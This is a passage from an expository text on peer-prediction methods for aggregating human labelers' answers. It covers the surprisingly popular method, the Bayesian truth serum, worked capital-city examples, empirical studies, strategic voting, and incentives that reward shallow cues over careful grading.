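A yes voter is in the left-hand column, so her probability that Philadelphia is the capital is 20 out of 30, or 2/3. A no voter is in the right-hand column, and her probability that it is not the capital is 5 out of 6. Each of them predicts the share of yes votes by weighting the two worlds accordingly:

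Yes voter: 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%

No voter: 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%

Philadelphia is not the capital, so 2/3 of people, or 67%, vote yes. Yes voters and no voters both predict a higher share than that. Even the no voters do, because they are fairly sure Philadelphia isn't the capital but still allow for the possibility that it is. The average prediction is 81% for yes and 19% for no. "No" wins because it gets 33% of the vote, more than predicted. If Philadelphia had been the capital, about 95% would have voted yes against an average prediction of 85%, and "yes" would have won.

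Real respondents showed a similar pattern in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019), where 67% said yes and the average prediction was 77%.

The proof that this works for any question with two possible answers has two steps. First, people who vote for an answer think it more likely than people who don't, so a vote for an answer is evidence in its favour, and the answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong. Second, each labeler's prediction is a weighted average of the vote shares in those two cases, so her prediction for the correct answer can't exceed its actual share, and it falls short unless she is certain that the answer is correct. Prelec and colleagues conclude that labelers on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer, provided that not everyone votes for it.

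The theorem also holds if labelers all use a cutoff other than 50%, such as calling a tumour malignant whenever they think there is at least a 20% chance that it is. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) gives a short version of the proof for two signals, in which both kinds of voter predict a share strictly between the shares in the two worlds.

### Why an honest answer pays

The Philadelphia model also shows why the truth serum can get honest answers from people who expect to be in the minority. This table gives the answer scores in each world if everyone else is honest, and what each kind of voter expects to earn on average, given her own probabilities for the two worlds:

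| Answer given | Score if Philadelphia is the capital | Score if it is not | Average expected by someone who believes yes | Average expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.11 | −0.19 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| No | −1.13 | +0.62 | −0.55 | +0.32 |

Each voter does best by giving her real opinion. A no voter expects 71% of the others to say yes, so if the overseer paid her for matching a random peer, she would say yes. Under the truth serum, she expects "yes" to be less common than people predict and "no" to be more common, so she says no.

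She expects this because she treats her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. Since her opinion is "no", she thinks "no" is more common than a yes voter thinks it is, so she expects yes voters to underestimate it. A yes voter reasons the same way about "yes". Neither needs to think her own answer will be the most common one, which output agreement does require.

In a large enough group, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck use their information-theoretic framework to show that no other equilibrium gives labelers a higher average answer score. However, as with the mutual-information rule, labelers would earn the same scores if they all swapped "yes" and "no".

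### Why votes and confidence are not enough

An overseer might hope to avoid the odd question about other people's votes by asking labelers how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues tested this idea on a second model, in which people say whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. It is, but people start out with odds of 2 to 1 against it. If Columbia is the capital, 2 in 3 people vote yes, and if it isn't, 1 in 6 do. Again in chances out of 36:

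| | She votes yes | She votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia is the capital | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia is not the capital | 4 | 20 |

A yes voter is 2/3 sure of her answer (8 out of 12) and a no voter is 5/6 sure of hers (20 out of 24), as in the Philadelphia model. Because Columbia is the capital, 2/3 of people vote yes, which also matches Philadelphia. An overseer who collects votes and confidences therefore sees the same data for both questions, although the right answers differ.

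Any method that uses only these data must give the same answer to both questions. Majority voting gives yes for both, which is wrong for Philadelphia. Choosing the more confident side's answer gives no for both, which is wrong for Columbia. Averaging everyone's probabilities gives exactly 50% for yes on both.

The vote predictions do differ. For Columbia, yes voters predict that 1/2 of people will say yes and no voters predict 1/4, so the average prediction across all voters is 42%. The actual share is 67%, well above that average, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer.

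This pair of questions illustrates a general result. Prelec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can work out the correct answer from the distribution of opinions and the probabilities that go with them, even with perfect data from infinitely many ideal reasoners. Their proof shows how to make any answer fit the data. It takes an answer and divides each group's share of the votes by the probability that the group gives to that answer. Rescaled to add up to one, the results are how common each opinion must have been in advance, averaged over the possible worlds, for the chosen answer to be true.

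Suppose 2/3 of labelers vote yes with confidence 2/3, and 1/3 vote no with confidence 5/6. Dividing each group's share of the vote by the probability it assigns to the correct answer gives the ratio of yes to no opinions that people must have expected. If the correct answer is no, the results are 2 and 0.4, so they expected five yes opinions for every no, as in the Philadelphia model. If it is yes, the results are 1 and 2, so they expected twice as many no opinions as yes, as in the Columbia model. The overseer can't tell which ratio the labelers expected without asking them something more.

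### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, more than one can be more popular than predicted. If labelers predict 60%, 20% and 20%, and the votes come out at 40%, 30% and 30%, the second and third answers both exceed their predictions. Prelec and colleagues handle this case with a more elaborate theorem, which shows how to find the labelers who put the most probability on the truth.

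It starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that a labeler gives to the true answer is proportional to

(actual share of labelers with her signal) ÷ (share expected in advance)

The constant of proportionality is the prior probability of the true answer, which is the same for everyone and so doesn't affect the ranking. If people with some signal are twice as common as anyone expected, that signal must fit the actual world well.

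The overseer can see the actual shares and work out the expected ones from the vote predictions. On the Philadelphia question, no voters predict that 5/7 of people will vote yes, and yes voters predict that 1/7 will vote no. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between these two predictions, 5 to 1, is also the ratio of yes to no opinions that people would have expected before forming their own. The expected shares were therefore 5/6 for yes and 1/6 for no. The actual share of no votes is twice its expected share, and that of yes votes is 0.8 times its expected share.

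These numbers, 2 and 0.8, are what Prelec and colleagues call prediction-normalized votes. For any number of answers, the formula is

*V*(*k*) = *x*ₖ Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ|ₖ / *p*ₖ|ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ|ₖ is the average prediction for answer *i* among people who voted for *k*. The ratio of 2 to 0.8 tells the overseer that no voters gave the truth 2.5 times as much probability as yes voters did. The model confirms this: no voters gave it 5/6 and yes voters gave it 1/3. The overseer gets the ratio without ever learning what the capital of Pennsylvania is.

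The theorem says that the correct answer has the highest prediction-normalized vote, if each signal goes with one answer and the people who vote for an answer give it more probability than anyone else does. That sounds harmless, but it can fail. In a counterexample from Prelec and colleagues, labelers with three different signals assign these probabilities:

| Signal | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Vote |
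|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Answer 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 0% | Answer 2 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | Answer 3 |

If answer 1 is correct, the labelers with signal 2 are the best informed, because they give it a 45% probability. But they vote for answer 2. The method correctly identifies them as the best informed, but an overseer who then followed their vote would choose the wrong answer.

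The right answer may even get no votes. Suppose people know that a coin is equally likely to be biased 2 to 1 towards heads, biased 2 to 1 towards tails, or fair, and each of them sees one toss. The coin is in fact fair. Those who see heads think it is most likely biased towards heads, and those who see tails think it is most likely biased towards tails, so no one votes for "fair". But if they also report their tosses, their probabilities for all three coins and their predictions of other people's tosses, the overseer can calculate how often each coin would land heads and pick the one that matches the even split of reported tosses.

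*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) turns this into a general procedure for any finite number of possible answers. Everyone reports their probabilities, and a few people also predict the average of those probabilities. In the Philadelphia model, the average probability for "yes" is 50%. A yes voter would predict an average of about 60%, and a no voter about 52%. The overseer also knows how likely each of these voters thinks the two worlds are, so the overseer can solve two equations for the average in each world. It would be 64% if Philadelphia were the capital and 50% if it weren't, so the observed 50% points to "no". The same calculation for Columbia gives 50% if it is the capital and 25% if it isn't, so the same observed average points to "yes".

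### Choosing an answer and scoring a person

The surprisingly popular rule selects an answer and the truth serum scores each labeler, but the two are closely related. McCoy shows that, under the conditions of the multiple-choice theorem, the correct answer is the one whose voters have the highest average truth serum score. Still, working out which labelers to trust is more demanding than finding the answer to a single question, such as the capital of Pennsylvania.

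The truth serum ranks ideal labelers by what they know. Prelec states that in the honest equilibrium, a labeler's total score is the logarithm of the probability that her signal led her to assign to the actual distribution of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no score +0.61 and people who vote yes score −0.31. The difference, 0.92, is the natural logarithm of 2.5, because those who vote no gave the actual world 2.5 times the probability that those who vote yes gave it.

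For Columbia, the no voters score −0.92 and the yes voters +0.46. On both questions, the dissenters make up a third of the crowd and are 5/6 sure of their answer, but they rank last for Columbia and first on the other question. No form of agreement scoring could distinguish the two groups of dissenters, because the votes are identical on both questions.

Most other rules that encourage honesty don't rank people this way. In *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) treat honest incentives and the ranking of experts as separate goals, and note that nearly all work since 2004 has pursued only the first. They prove that a rule must rank labelers by the probabilities they gave to the actual state of the world if honesty is an equilibrium under the rule and payments in that equilibrium depend on those probabilities. Under a further technical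 condition, the payments must be logarithmic, as in the truth serum.

A score on a single question is still weak evidence about a person. Suppose one of the ten people who wrote "Maine" chose it by tossing a coin and predicted that each state would get 50% of the answers. She gets the same answer score as the nine experts, about 1.07, but loses 0.37 for her poor prediction. Her total of 0.70 is lower than the experts' totals but higher than those of all ninety members of the crowd.

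Over many questions, luck like this averages out. In the yes-or-no example, a tenth of the labelers are always right and the crowd errs together on 30% of the questions. If the crowd always predicts that 97% of people will agree with it, and the experts always predict the split correctly, an expert's average truth serum score is 0.34 and a crowd member's is −0.04. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance agreement, the expert scored lower than the crowd member, 0.23 to 0.47.

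### What the theorems assume

Kong and Schoenebeck list four assumptions behind the truth serum: labelers share a prior, the prior treats them all alike, their signals are independent given the state of the world, and the group is large. The theorems also assume that labelers are Bayesian, meaning that they update their probabilities correctly and use their own signal to infer other people's.

The theory assumes that the crowd reasons in a sophisticated way. For the Africa example to fit it, a crowd member would have to think something like, "If the answer were Maine, about 10% of people would know it. If it were Florida, almost nobody would say Maine. I think there's a 30% chance that it's Maine, so I predict 3%." But the crowd in the example has never considered Maine, and predicts 3% only to allow for slips. The experts still score highest, but no theorem guarantees this result.

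Prelec and colleagues show that the surprisingly popular rule still works if labelers depart from ideal reasoning by considering only the world they find more likely when they predict the votes.

Independence matters because the argument compares the actual votes with those that people would expect in each world. If everyone relies on the same few news sources, one misleading report can shift the whole crowd's answers, and the votes will match neither world. Chen and colleagues relax this assumption to let each person's signal be related to those of a limited number of others, but they say even the weaker version would be hard to defend for political questions with shared news sources.

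The truth serum also fails in small groups, for a more basic reason. If one of three labelers answers "Ohio" and the other two predict 1% for Ohio, her own vote makes its share a third. Even if she correctly predicts that share, her answer score is about +2.3, better than any expert got in the Africa example. In a group of a hundred, her vote would make the share 1%, and she would gain nothing. Lehmann considers the need for a large pool of labelers a major drawback of the method. Later versions make honesty an equilibrium in small groups, but Cvitanić and colleagues describe that line of work as concerned with incentives, not ranking.

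The theory also assumes that labelers care only about their scores. The surprisingly popular rule by itself includes no payments, so someone who wants a particular answer to win could vote for it and predict that very few others will. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people based on their truth serum scores.

Schoenebeck and Tao avoid payments by changing the voting rule. In their example, a university department decides whether to hire someone. Members who would accept the candidate whatever their colleagues think can say so, and the rule counts each of them as a vote to accept with a prediction of zero. It does the opposite for committed opponents. The rule compares the votes with the median prediction instead of the average. Committed supporters have nothing to gain from lying, because the rule already counts them in the way that most favors acceptance. In a large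 department, even a coalition of members can't gain by lying.

Finally, the labelers' evidence has to be good enough to settle the question. Prelec makes this a condition for ranking people because the scores measure how much probability each person gave to the actual distribution of opinion, which equals the probability she gave to the truth only if that distribution reveals the truth. If the evidence available to everyone is incomplete or misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can best fit the evidence and still be false. Prelec and colleagues therefore suggest that an overseer ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that global temperature will increase by more than 5%, rather than whether it will.

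## How well the surprisingly popular method finds a knowledgeable minority

In theory, the surprisingly popular method always selects the answer that best fits the group's evidence if the group is large and its members are ideal reasoners. Real labelers may be careless or have no idea how others will vote, so Prelec and colleagues tested the method on a total of 490 yes-or-no items across seven studies.

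| Topic | Who answered | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 business students at MIT | 50 |
| State capitals | 32 students at Princeton | 50 |
| State capitals | 33 members of the MIT community | 50 |
| General knowledge | 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site | 80 |
| Skin lesions: benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Artworks: worth more than $30,000? | 20 graduate students at MIT | 90 |
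| Artworks: worth more than $30,000? | 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers | 90 |

Each item on capitals stated that a state's largest city was its capital. Participants said whether this was true and what percentage of the others would say it was. The dermatologists were in two groups, each of which saw 60 of the 80 images. Biopsies had already shown which lesions were malignant.

Across all 490 items, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer mistakes than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also had the highest Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy that discounts right answers expected by chance, in every study.

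The method also beat two rules based on confidence. In McCoy's later thesis, which gives this comparison for 210 items, the method made 30.8% fewer mistakes than majority voting, 21.1% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, though the last difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The original article gives the comparison for 290 items, but the three studies that asked about confidence had only 210 in total.

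Three groups answered the same 50 items on capitals, so McCoy could see which states each method got wrong repeatedly. The majority was wrong about some states every time, whereas the few states that the surprisingly popular answer got wrong varied from group to group. Many of the surprisingly popular method's mistakes were therefore probably due to chance in small samples, and larger groups should make fewer of them. Larger groups would not correct the majority's repeated mistakes, such as choosing Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania.

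### How many votes a minority needs

The method in effect changes how many votes an answer needs to win, and the vote predictions show by how much. Suppose that people who vote yes predict on average that a share *y* of people will vote yes, and people who vote no predict a share *n*. If the actual share of yes votes is *s*, the average prediction is *sy* + (1 − *s*)*n*. "Yes" is surprisingly popular if *s* is larger than this, which works out as

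*s* > *n* / (1 + *n* − *y*)

Prelec and colleagues report the average predictions for each topic, so we can estimate the share that "yes" typically needed. These estimates are rough because predictions varied from item to item.

| Claim | No voters predict | Yes voters predict | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This city is the state capital | 49% | 73% | 64% |
| This general knowledge statement is true | 45% | 59% | 52% |
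| This lesion is malignant | 34% | 79% | 62% |
| This artwork is worth more than $30,000 (students) | 22% | 46% | 29% |
| This artwork is worth more than $30,000 (professionals) | 14% | 53% | 23% |

The art studies show why a lower threshold can help. Both students and professionals strongly favoured low prices in their guesses. This can be reasonable for one person, since expensive works are rare and someone who doesn't recognise a picture should probably guess that it is cheap. But everyone on the panel knows this, and a majority vote counts the same fact once for each voter. When the true price was $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying that the work was worth more than $30,000, while the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance.

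Voters expected few others to choose the high price, so it could win with fewer votes. Prelec and colleagues found that the method cut the share of votes needed for a "high price" verdict from 50% to about 25%, in line with the estimates in the table. If 30% of the professionals recognise a valuable work, their votes are now enough, but on a panel of 20 that is six votes, only about one more than needed.

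On general knowledge, the estimated bar is 52%, almost the same as for majority voting. Prelec and colleagues used pilot tests to choose items so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the average prediction fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of these items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

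The participants may have had little idea what others thought about whether Abkhazia is a disputed territory in Georgia. They may also not have tried hard to work it out, since they received a flat fee however well they predicted and took an average of only 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence rating and a vote prediction.

### Forecasts

Results are weaker for events that haven't happened yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict the winners of all 256 games in a National Football League (NFL) season, and applied the method to those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported 174 correct predictions, slightly more than majority voting got. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrected a coding error and reduced the figure to 170, slightly fewer than the majority of the same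 people got right.

Still, 170 correct predictions were more than 69 of the 94 media experts in the comparison made. But the vote predictions did not contribute much. The method was right in 41 games where the majority was wrong or tied, and wrong in 39 games where the majority was right, so choosing at random whenever the two disagreed would have done about as well.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more forecasting studies, all preregistered. Students predicted football games, Mechanical Turk workers predicted races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group recruited largely from online basketball and betting forums predicted basketball games. In the first two studies, the researchers also tested participants' knowledge to analyse the high scorers separately.

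| Events | Forecasters | Majority correct | Confidence-weighted vote correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
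| 110 election races | Perfect scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Basketball followers | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The method narrowly did best in all three groups with proven knowledge. Across those groups, it got 534 of 791 forecasts right, while majority voting got 521.5 (counting ties as half). It gave no clear benefit in the unselected groups, and it did worst among people who merely rated themselves as experts. In all three studies, statistical models from the website FiveThirtyEight beat every way of combining the participants' forecasts. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

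Some people know for certain that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, and they know that many others don't. Nobody knows who will win a football game before it is played. A minority may have better reasons for its forecast, but those reasons often turn out to be wrong, and the minority may not know how its reasons differ from everyone else's. These differences probably affect how well the surprisingly popular method works.

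### Rankings

Sometimes an overseer wants to rank several items. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and few labelers could predict what share of the others will choose each ranking. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues therefore asked simpler questions in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021). They had 720 Mechanical Turk workers compare four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Workers gave either a full ranking or just their top choice, and predicted either a full ranking or just the most common top choice, depending on the version.

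The researchers then applied the method to each pair of items separately. A predicted ranking contains no percentages, so they used two parameters to convert it into percentages. They chose the parameter values that worked best on 15 of their 60 questions.

The workers' votes were wrong about the top item roughly as often as random picks, which would be wrong 75% of the time. Their predictions of other people's votes were about as bad, but combining the two gave significantly fewer errors. When workers gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the method beat all the standard voting rules in the comparison, even though those rules used three times as many votes. Hosseini and colleagues also found that asking for a top choice and a full predicted ranking gave better results than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice, and workers found the two about equally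 difficult.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended this approach to ranking 36 items. Each of their 432 participants saw only a few sets of five items. Because the sets overlapped, the researchers could combine the answers into a ranking of all 36, which was again more accurate than rankings from standard voting rules.

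Both ranking studies had advantages that an overseer might lack. In every set, neighbouring items were six places apart in the true ranking, which kept the questions from being too hard. Choosing the two conversion numbers in the 2021 study also required known answers.

### Vote predictions as a sign of expertise

An overseer may also hope to use vote predictions to find the people worth listening to. McCoy tested this with ten open-ended questions like those in the cognitive reflection test, where a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

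Each participant saw one question, predicted the three most common answers and their shares, and then gave their own answer and their confidence in it. At least 26 people answered each question. The surprisingly popular answer was correct for all ten questions, while majority voting and confidence-weighted voting each got seven right. Ten questions are too few to rule out chance.

McCoy then scored each person with the Bayesian truth serum and treated the score as a measure of expertise. Groups of high scorers were more accurate on average than equally large groups of the most confident people or of people who gave the most common answers. On all ten questions, weighting votes by these scores also gave the correct answer more weight than weighting them by confidence did.

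This information comes from an asymmetry in people's predictions. Among those who answered correctly, 88% included the most common wrong answer in their three predictions, while only 10% of those who answered wrongly included the correct one. McCoy suggests that people who find the right answer have usually thought of the tempting wrong answer first and rejected it, so they know that others will choose it. They would not have to be better at predicting other people in general.

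Each person in this study answered only one question, so the study can't show whether a high score on one question predicts a correct answer to the next, which an overseer needs to know when deciding whom to rehire. The forecasting experiments by Wang, Liu and Chen, described earlier, are better evidence of lasting skill, but they scored people over many events.

### When the method misses the expert

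The method can fail when too few people know the correct answer, because the share who choose it must still exceed the share predicted to choose it. In the pilot tests for the general knowledge study, only 30% of people knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. With the typical predictions in that study, 52% would have needed to choose the correct answer.

The overseer can raise the share of experts by choosing the panel more carefully. When Rutchick and colleagues narrowed their football forecasters to the top fifth on the quiz, the surprisingly popular method got 19 more games right, and majority voting got 11 more. But the overseer needs verified answers to mark a quiz, and asking people to rate their own knowledge did not work as a substitute.

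The method can fail when experts overestimate how many people know the answer. In the Africa example, Maine wins easily because the experts know how few people will choose it. If they predicted 73% for Maine instead of 10%, the average prediction would rise to 10%, which is Maine's share of the vote. If they predicted more than 73%, the method would choose Florida.

People sometimes overestimate how many others know what they know. On McCoy's reasoning questions where the most common answer was wrong, 28% of those who answered correctly expected their answer to be the most common. This didn't make the method fail on any of the ten questions.

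Prelec and colleagues suggest some ways to improve predictions, though they hadn't tested them. An overseer could pay for accurate predictions, tell labelers who else is on the panel, or ask them to consider whether they might be in the minority. It may also help not to ask about confidence first, because people can confuse being sure of an answer with expecting others to agree.

On half of McCoy's questions, nobody who answered wrongly listed the correct answer among the three they expected to be most common. The theory doesn't cover crowds that are unaware of the correct answer, but in practice their ignorance can help the experts, because even a few votes for an answer that nobody expected are surprising. McCoy filled in the missing predictions by spreading each person's leftover percentage evenly over the other answers that participants gave, but 62% of people had nothing left over because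 their three predictions already added up to 100%.

A few votes can also make a silly answer surprisingly popular. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. The members have information that others lack, but it is false. If everyone in the world answered a survey about this, the sect's answer would get more votes than outsiders predicted, so the method would choose it.

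In the football study by Lee and colleagues, participants expected 20% of the group to back the Cleveland Browns against the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did. The method therefore chose the Browns, but the Steelers won. The group was so small that one person changing sides would have moved the Browns' share by more than two percentage points.

An overseer could require a larger surprise before overruling the majority. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, proposes a rule that does this, although its main purpose is to resist manipulation. An answer wins if

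*s* + λ(½ − *m*) > ½

where *s* is its share of the votes, *m* is the median prediction of that share, and λ is a number that the overseer chooses. At λ = 0 this is majority voting. At λ = 1 it is the surprisingly popular method with a median in place of the average. The next table shows how many votes the Browns and Maine would need at different settings, assuming that the median prediction for the Browns was also 20%.

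| λ | Votes the Browns need (they got 22%) | Votes Maine needs (it gets 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 3% |

In Riley's simulations, the best setting for honest labelers was about 0.7 to 0.8. That would have been cautious enough to reject the Browns, but would also have rejected Maine. A setting of 0.9 gets both right, but the overseer can't know this in advance and would need questions with known answers to find the setting that suits their labelers.

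Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal reasoners answering randomly generated yes-or-no questions. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. The surprisingly popular method was almost always right in large groups, and good but imperfect in small ones. An example from Riley shows that small groups can still benefit from the method.

Three judges must decide whether a debating team from Harvard or a team of prison inmates is better. Each is equally likely to be the better team, but the judges lean towards the inmates. If the inmates are better, each judge has a 90% chance of favouring them, but if Harvard is better, each has only a 40% chance of favouring Harvard. A majority vote picks the better team 66% of the time. The surprisingly popular method picks Harvard if even one judge favours it. A judge who favours Harvard predicts 34% support for it, and a judge who favours the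 inmates predicts 22%, so a single vote gives Harvard more support (33%) than the judges predict on average (26%). This method picks the better team about 75% of the time.

Small studies can also miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated a thousand studies, each with 30 ideal reasoners and 50 questions. The surprisingly popular method was significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of them, and majority voting was never significantly better. McCoy's ten questions were therefore probably too few to settle the matter. Small sample size is a less plausible explanation for the sports results, because those studies covered hundreds of games.

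### Labelers who care which answer wins

In Riley's example, the method works if the judges are honest. But judges who want their favourite team to win, whether Harvard or the inmates, can lie by predicting that everyone else favours the other team.

When all the judges do this, the average prediction for Harvard equals the share of judges who voted against it. Harvard's share of the vote exceeds that prediction only if more than half the judges voted for it, so the method gives the same answer as majority voting.

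Riley proves that a cleverer rule can't avoid this, under certain conditions. Each person has an opinion on a question with two possible answers, predicts what share of the others hold each opinion, and wants her own opinion to win. The rule may use both opinions and predictions, but it must have these properties:

- It is deterministic: the same reports always give the same verdict, and the rule may decline to choose only when opinions are exactly tied.
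- It is neutral: swapping the names of the two answers swaps the verdict.
- It is anonymous: it makes no difference who gave which report.
- It is robustly implementable. To check this, take a person's opinion and prediction, and consider every belief about the others that fits her prediction. Cross out any strategy that is never better than some alternative under these beliefs and is sometimes worse. Then repeat the process, assuming that nobody uses a strategy already crossed out. The strategies that remain must always lead to the verdict that the rule would give if everyone were honest.

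Any rule with all four properties agrees with majority voting whenever every prediction is strictly between 0% and 100%, so the vote predictions make no difference in those cases. The exception for predictions of 0% or 100% covers cases where people say something impossible. For instance, if all three judges favour Harvard and each claims that no other judge does, a rule can have all four properties and still declare the inmates the winners.

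A rule could also use predictions to set the odds of a lottery between the two answers. Riley works out the general form of such rules and shows that some of them depend on predictions while keeping people honest. But for every group size and kind of question Riley tried, a computer search for the most accurate one found a rule that ignored the predictions. This rule followed the majority, except that it sometimes tossed a coin when the vote was close. The search was numerical, so it doesn't prove that no better lottery exists.

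The theorem applies to people who want their own opinion to win whether or not it is true. A hired labeler probably doesn't care whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but a company judging a rival's product might care a great deal about the verdict. The voting rule for university departments in the last section avoids the theorem because it assumes that some members want the right decision, and it lets those committed to one side say so.

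Riley's median rule still helps if only some labelers are strategic. Strategic labelers on the two sides make opposite extreme predictions, which largely cancel out. The median therefore stays among the honest predictions until strategic labelers are well over half the group. In simulations where half the labelers were strategic, rules of this kind made 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority voting. If all labelers are strategic, the median rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

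Prelec and colleagues' remedy, paying labelers by their Bayesian truth serum scores, assumes that labelers care more about the money than about which answer is chosen. Riley warns that if the overseer also uses these scores to choose the answer, a single labeler can make an answer lose. The labeler could vote for the answer they dislike and give an absurd prediction of how others will vote. Their hugely negative score would then lower the average for that answer's supporters.

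### Questions that suit the method

The method works best when some labelers know the answer and can see why others get it wrong. Prelec told Scientific American that in most cases "the expert knows what the non-expert will think". Rutchick and colleagues give a good example, the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. People tend to say east because Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is about 86 miles further west than Los Angeles. Anyone who knows this can easily guess what most people will say.

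Art prices suit the method for a slightly different reason. The professionals often weren't sure of the answer, but they all relied on knowing that expensive works are rare. Their predictions of the vote let the overseer correct for this shared knowledge. The same could be true of other judgments where labelers know that one answer is usually right, such as screening for a rare fault.

There is less reason to use the method for forecasts unless the overseer can first test the forecasters' knowledge, and even then the gains so far have been small. For obscure facts, the method's usefulness depends on whether labelers have any idea what others believe. The overseer can check this without an answer key by looking at labelers' predictions of how others will answer. If most predictions are close to an even split, they have added little, and the method will nearly always pick the majority's answer.

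Comparing the two sides' predictions is also useful. On the Philadelphia question, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outvoted. This pattern would be expected if the minority knew something the majority didn't. But a secret sect that knew how few members it had would produce the same pattern, so an overseer who sees it has reason to check the question before overruling the majority.

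## Paying for deep knowledge when shallow cues produce more agreement

The surprisingly popular method relies on knowledge that some labelers already have. Labelers could often learn more with more effort, for instance by reading an essay closely instead of glancing at its length and grammar. Length and grammar are shallow cues, features that are easy to notice and that everyone sees the same way. If pay depends on agreement, a labeler may earn more by reporting a shallow cue than by reading closely. The overseer, who wanted the argument graded, then gets grades based on grammar.

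Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem with a simple model. For each item, a labeler can make an effort to observe an informative signal about its quality. She can also observe, without effort, a cue that is unrelated to quality and looks exactly the same to everyone. For example, a restaurant reviewer could go by the decor without eating there. The results also extend to cues that are partly related to quality.

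### How often readers agree about an essay

Kong and Schoenebeck give a numerical example in the paper that introduced the Maine question. Half of the essays in a set have good content and half have bad. The writing is good in 80% of the essays with good content and 20% of those with bad content, and length is unrelated to either. Readers always judge length correctly, but they judge writing correctly 90% of the time and content, or quality, only 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent.

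| Verdict on | Right | Two readers agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Writing | 90% | 82% | 0.32 |
| Quality | 70% | 58% | 0.08 |

The last column shows what each reader would earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance agreement. Each reader would earn about six times as much if everyone graded by length as they would if everyone graded by quality, and they wouldn't have to do the reading.

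If all of a reader's peers grade by quality, she earns nothing on average by grading by length, so careful grading can be an equilibrium. But once more than about 14% of her peers grade by length, she earns more by doing the same, even if reading takes her no effort.

Readers have an even stronger incentive to report their verdict on the writing. A reader who does so will match an honest peer's verdict on quality 59.6% of the time, compared with 58% if she reports her own verdict on quality, so she gains by switching even if all her peers are careful and honest.

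This happens because the writing is a good guide to quality. A single reader's verdict on the writing is right about the quality 74% of the time, which is better than the 70% for a careful verdict. An overseer might reasonably ask why they should pay for careful reading at all. The answer depends on how many readers they have:

| Readers | Majority verdict on quality is right | Majority verdict on writing is right about quality |
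|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

Readers who judge an essay's content by its writing can be right at most 80% of the time, because one essay in five has good content and bad writing or the reverse. These essays are like the misleading questions in earlier examples. Adding more readers won't help with them unless those readers judge the content itself.

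### Why the overseer can't tell which signal they are getting

Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the most profitable option if the rule uses only the labelers' reports and the overseer doesn't know in advance how the signals are distributed.

To prove this, take any rule under which careful, honest grading is an equilibrium in some class, and suppose it pays each student 10. Suppose the class could also grade by a shallow cue, such as layout, that follows exactly the same statistical pattern as the careful verdicts, so that each grade is equally common under both and students agree equally often. If everyone reports the layout, the overseer receives the same kind of data as before, so the rule again pays each student 10. Reporting the layout is also an equilibrium, for the same reason that careful grading was. But if careful reading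 takes effort that each student values at 2, they net 8 from reading and 10 from using the layout, so they all prefer the layout.

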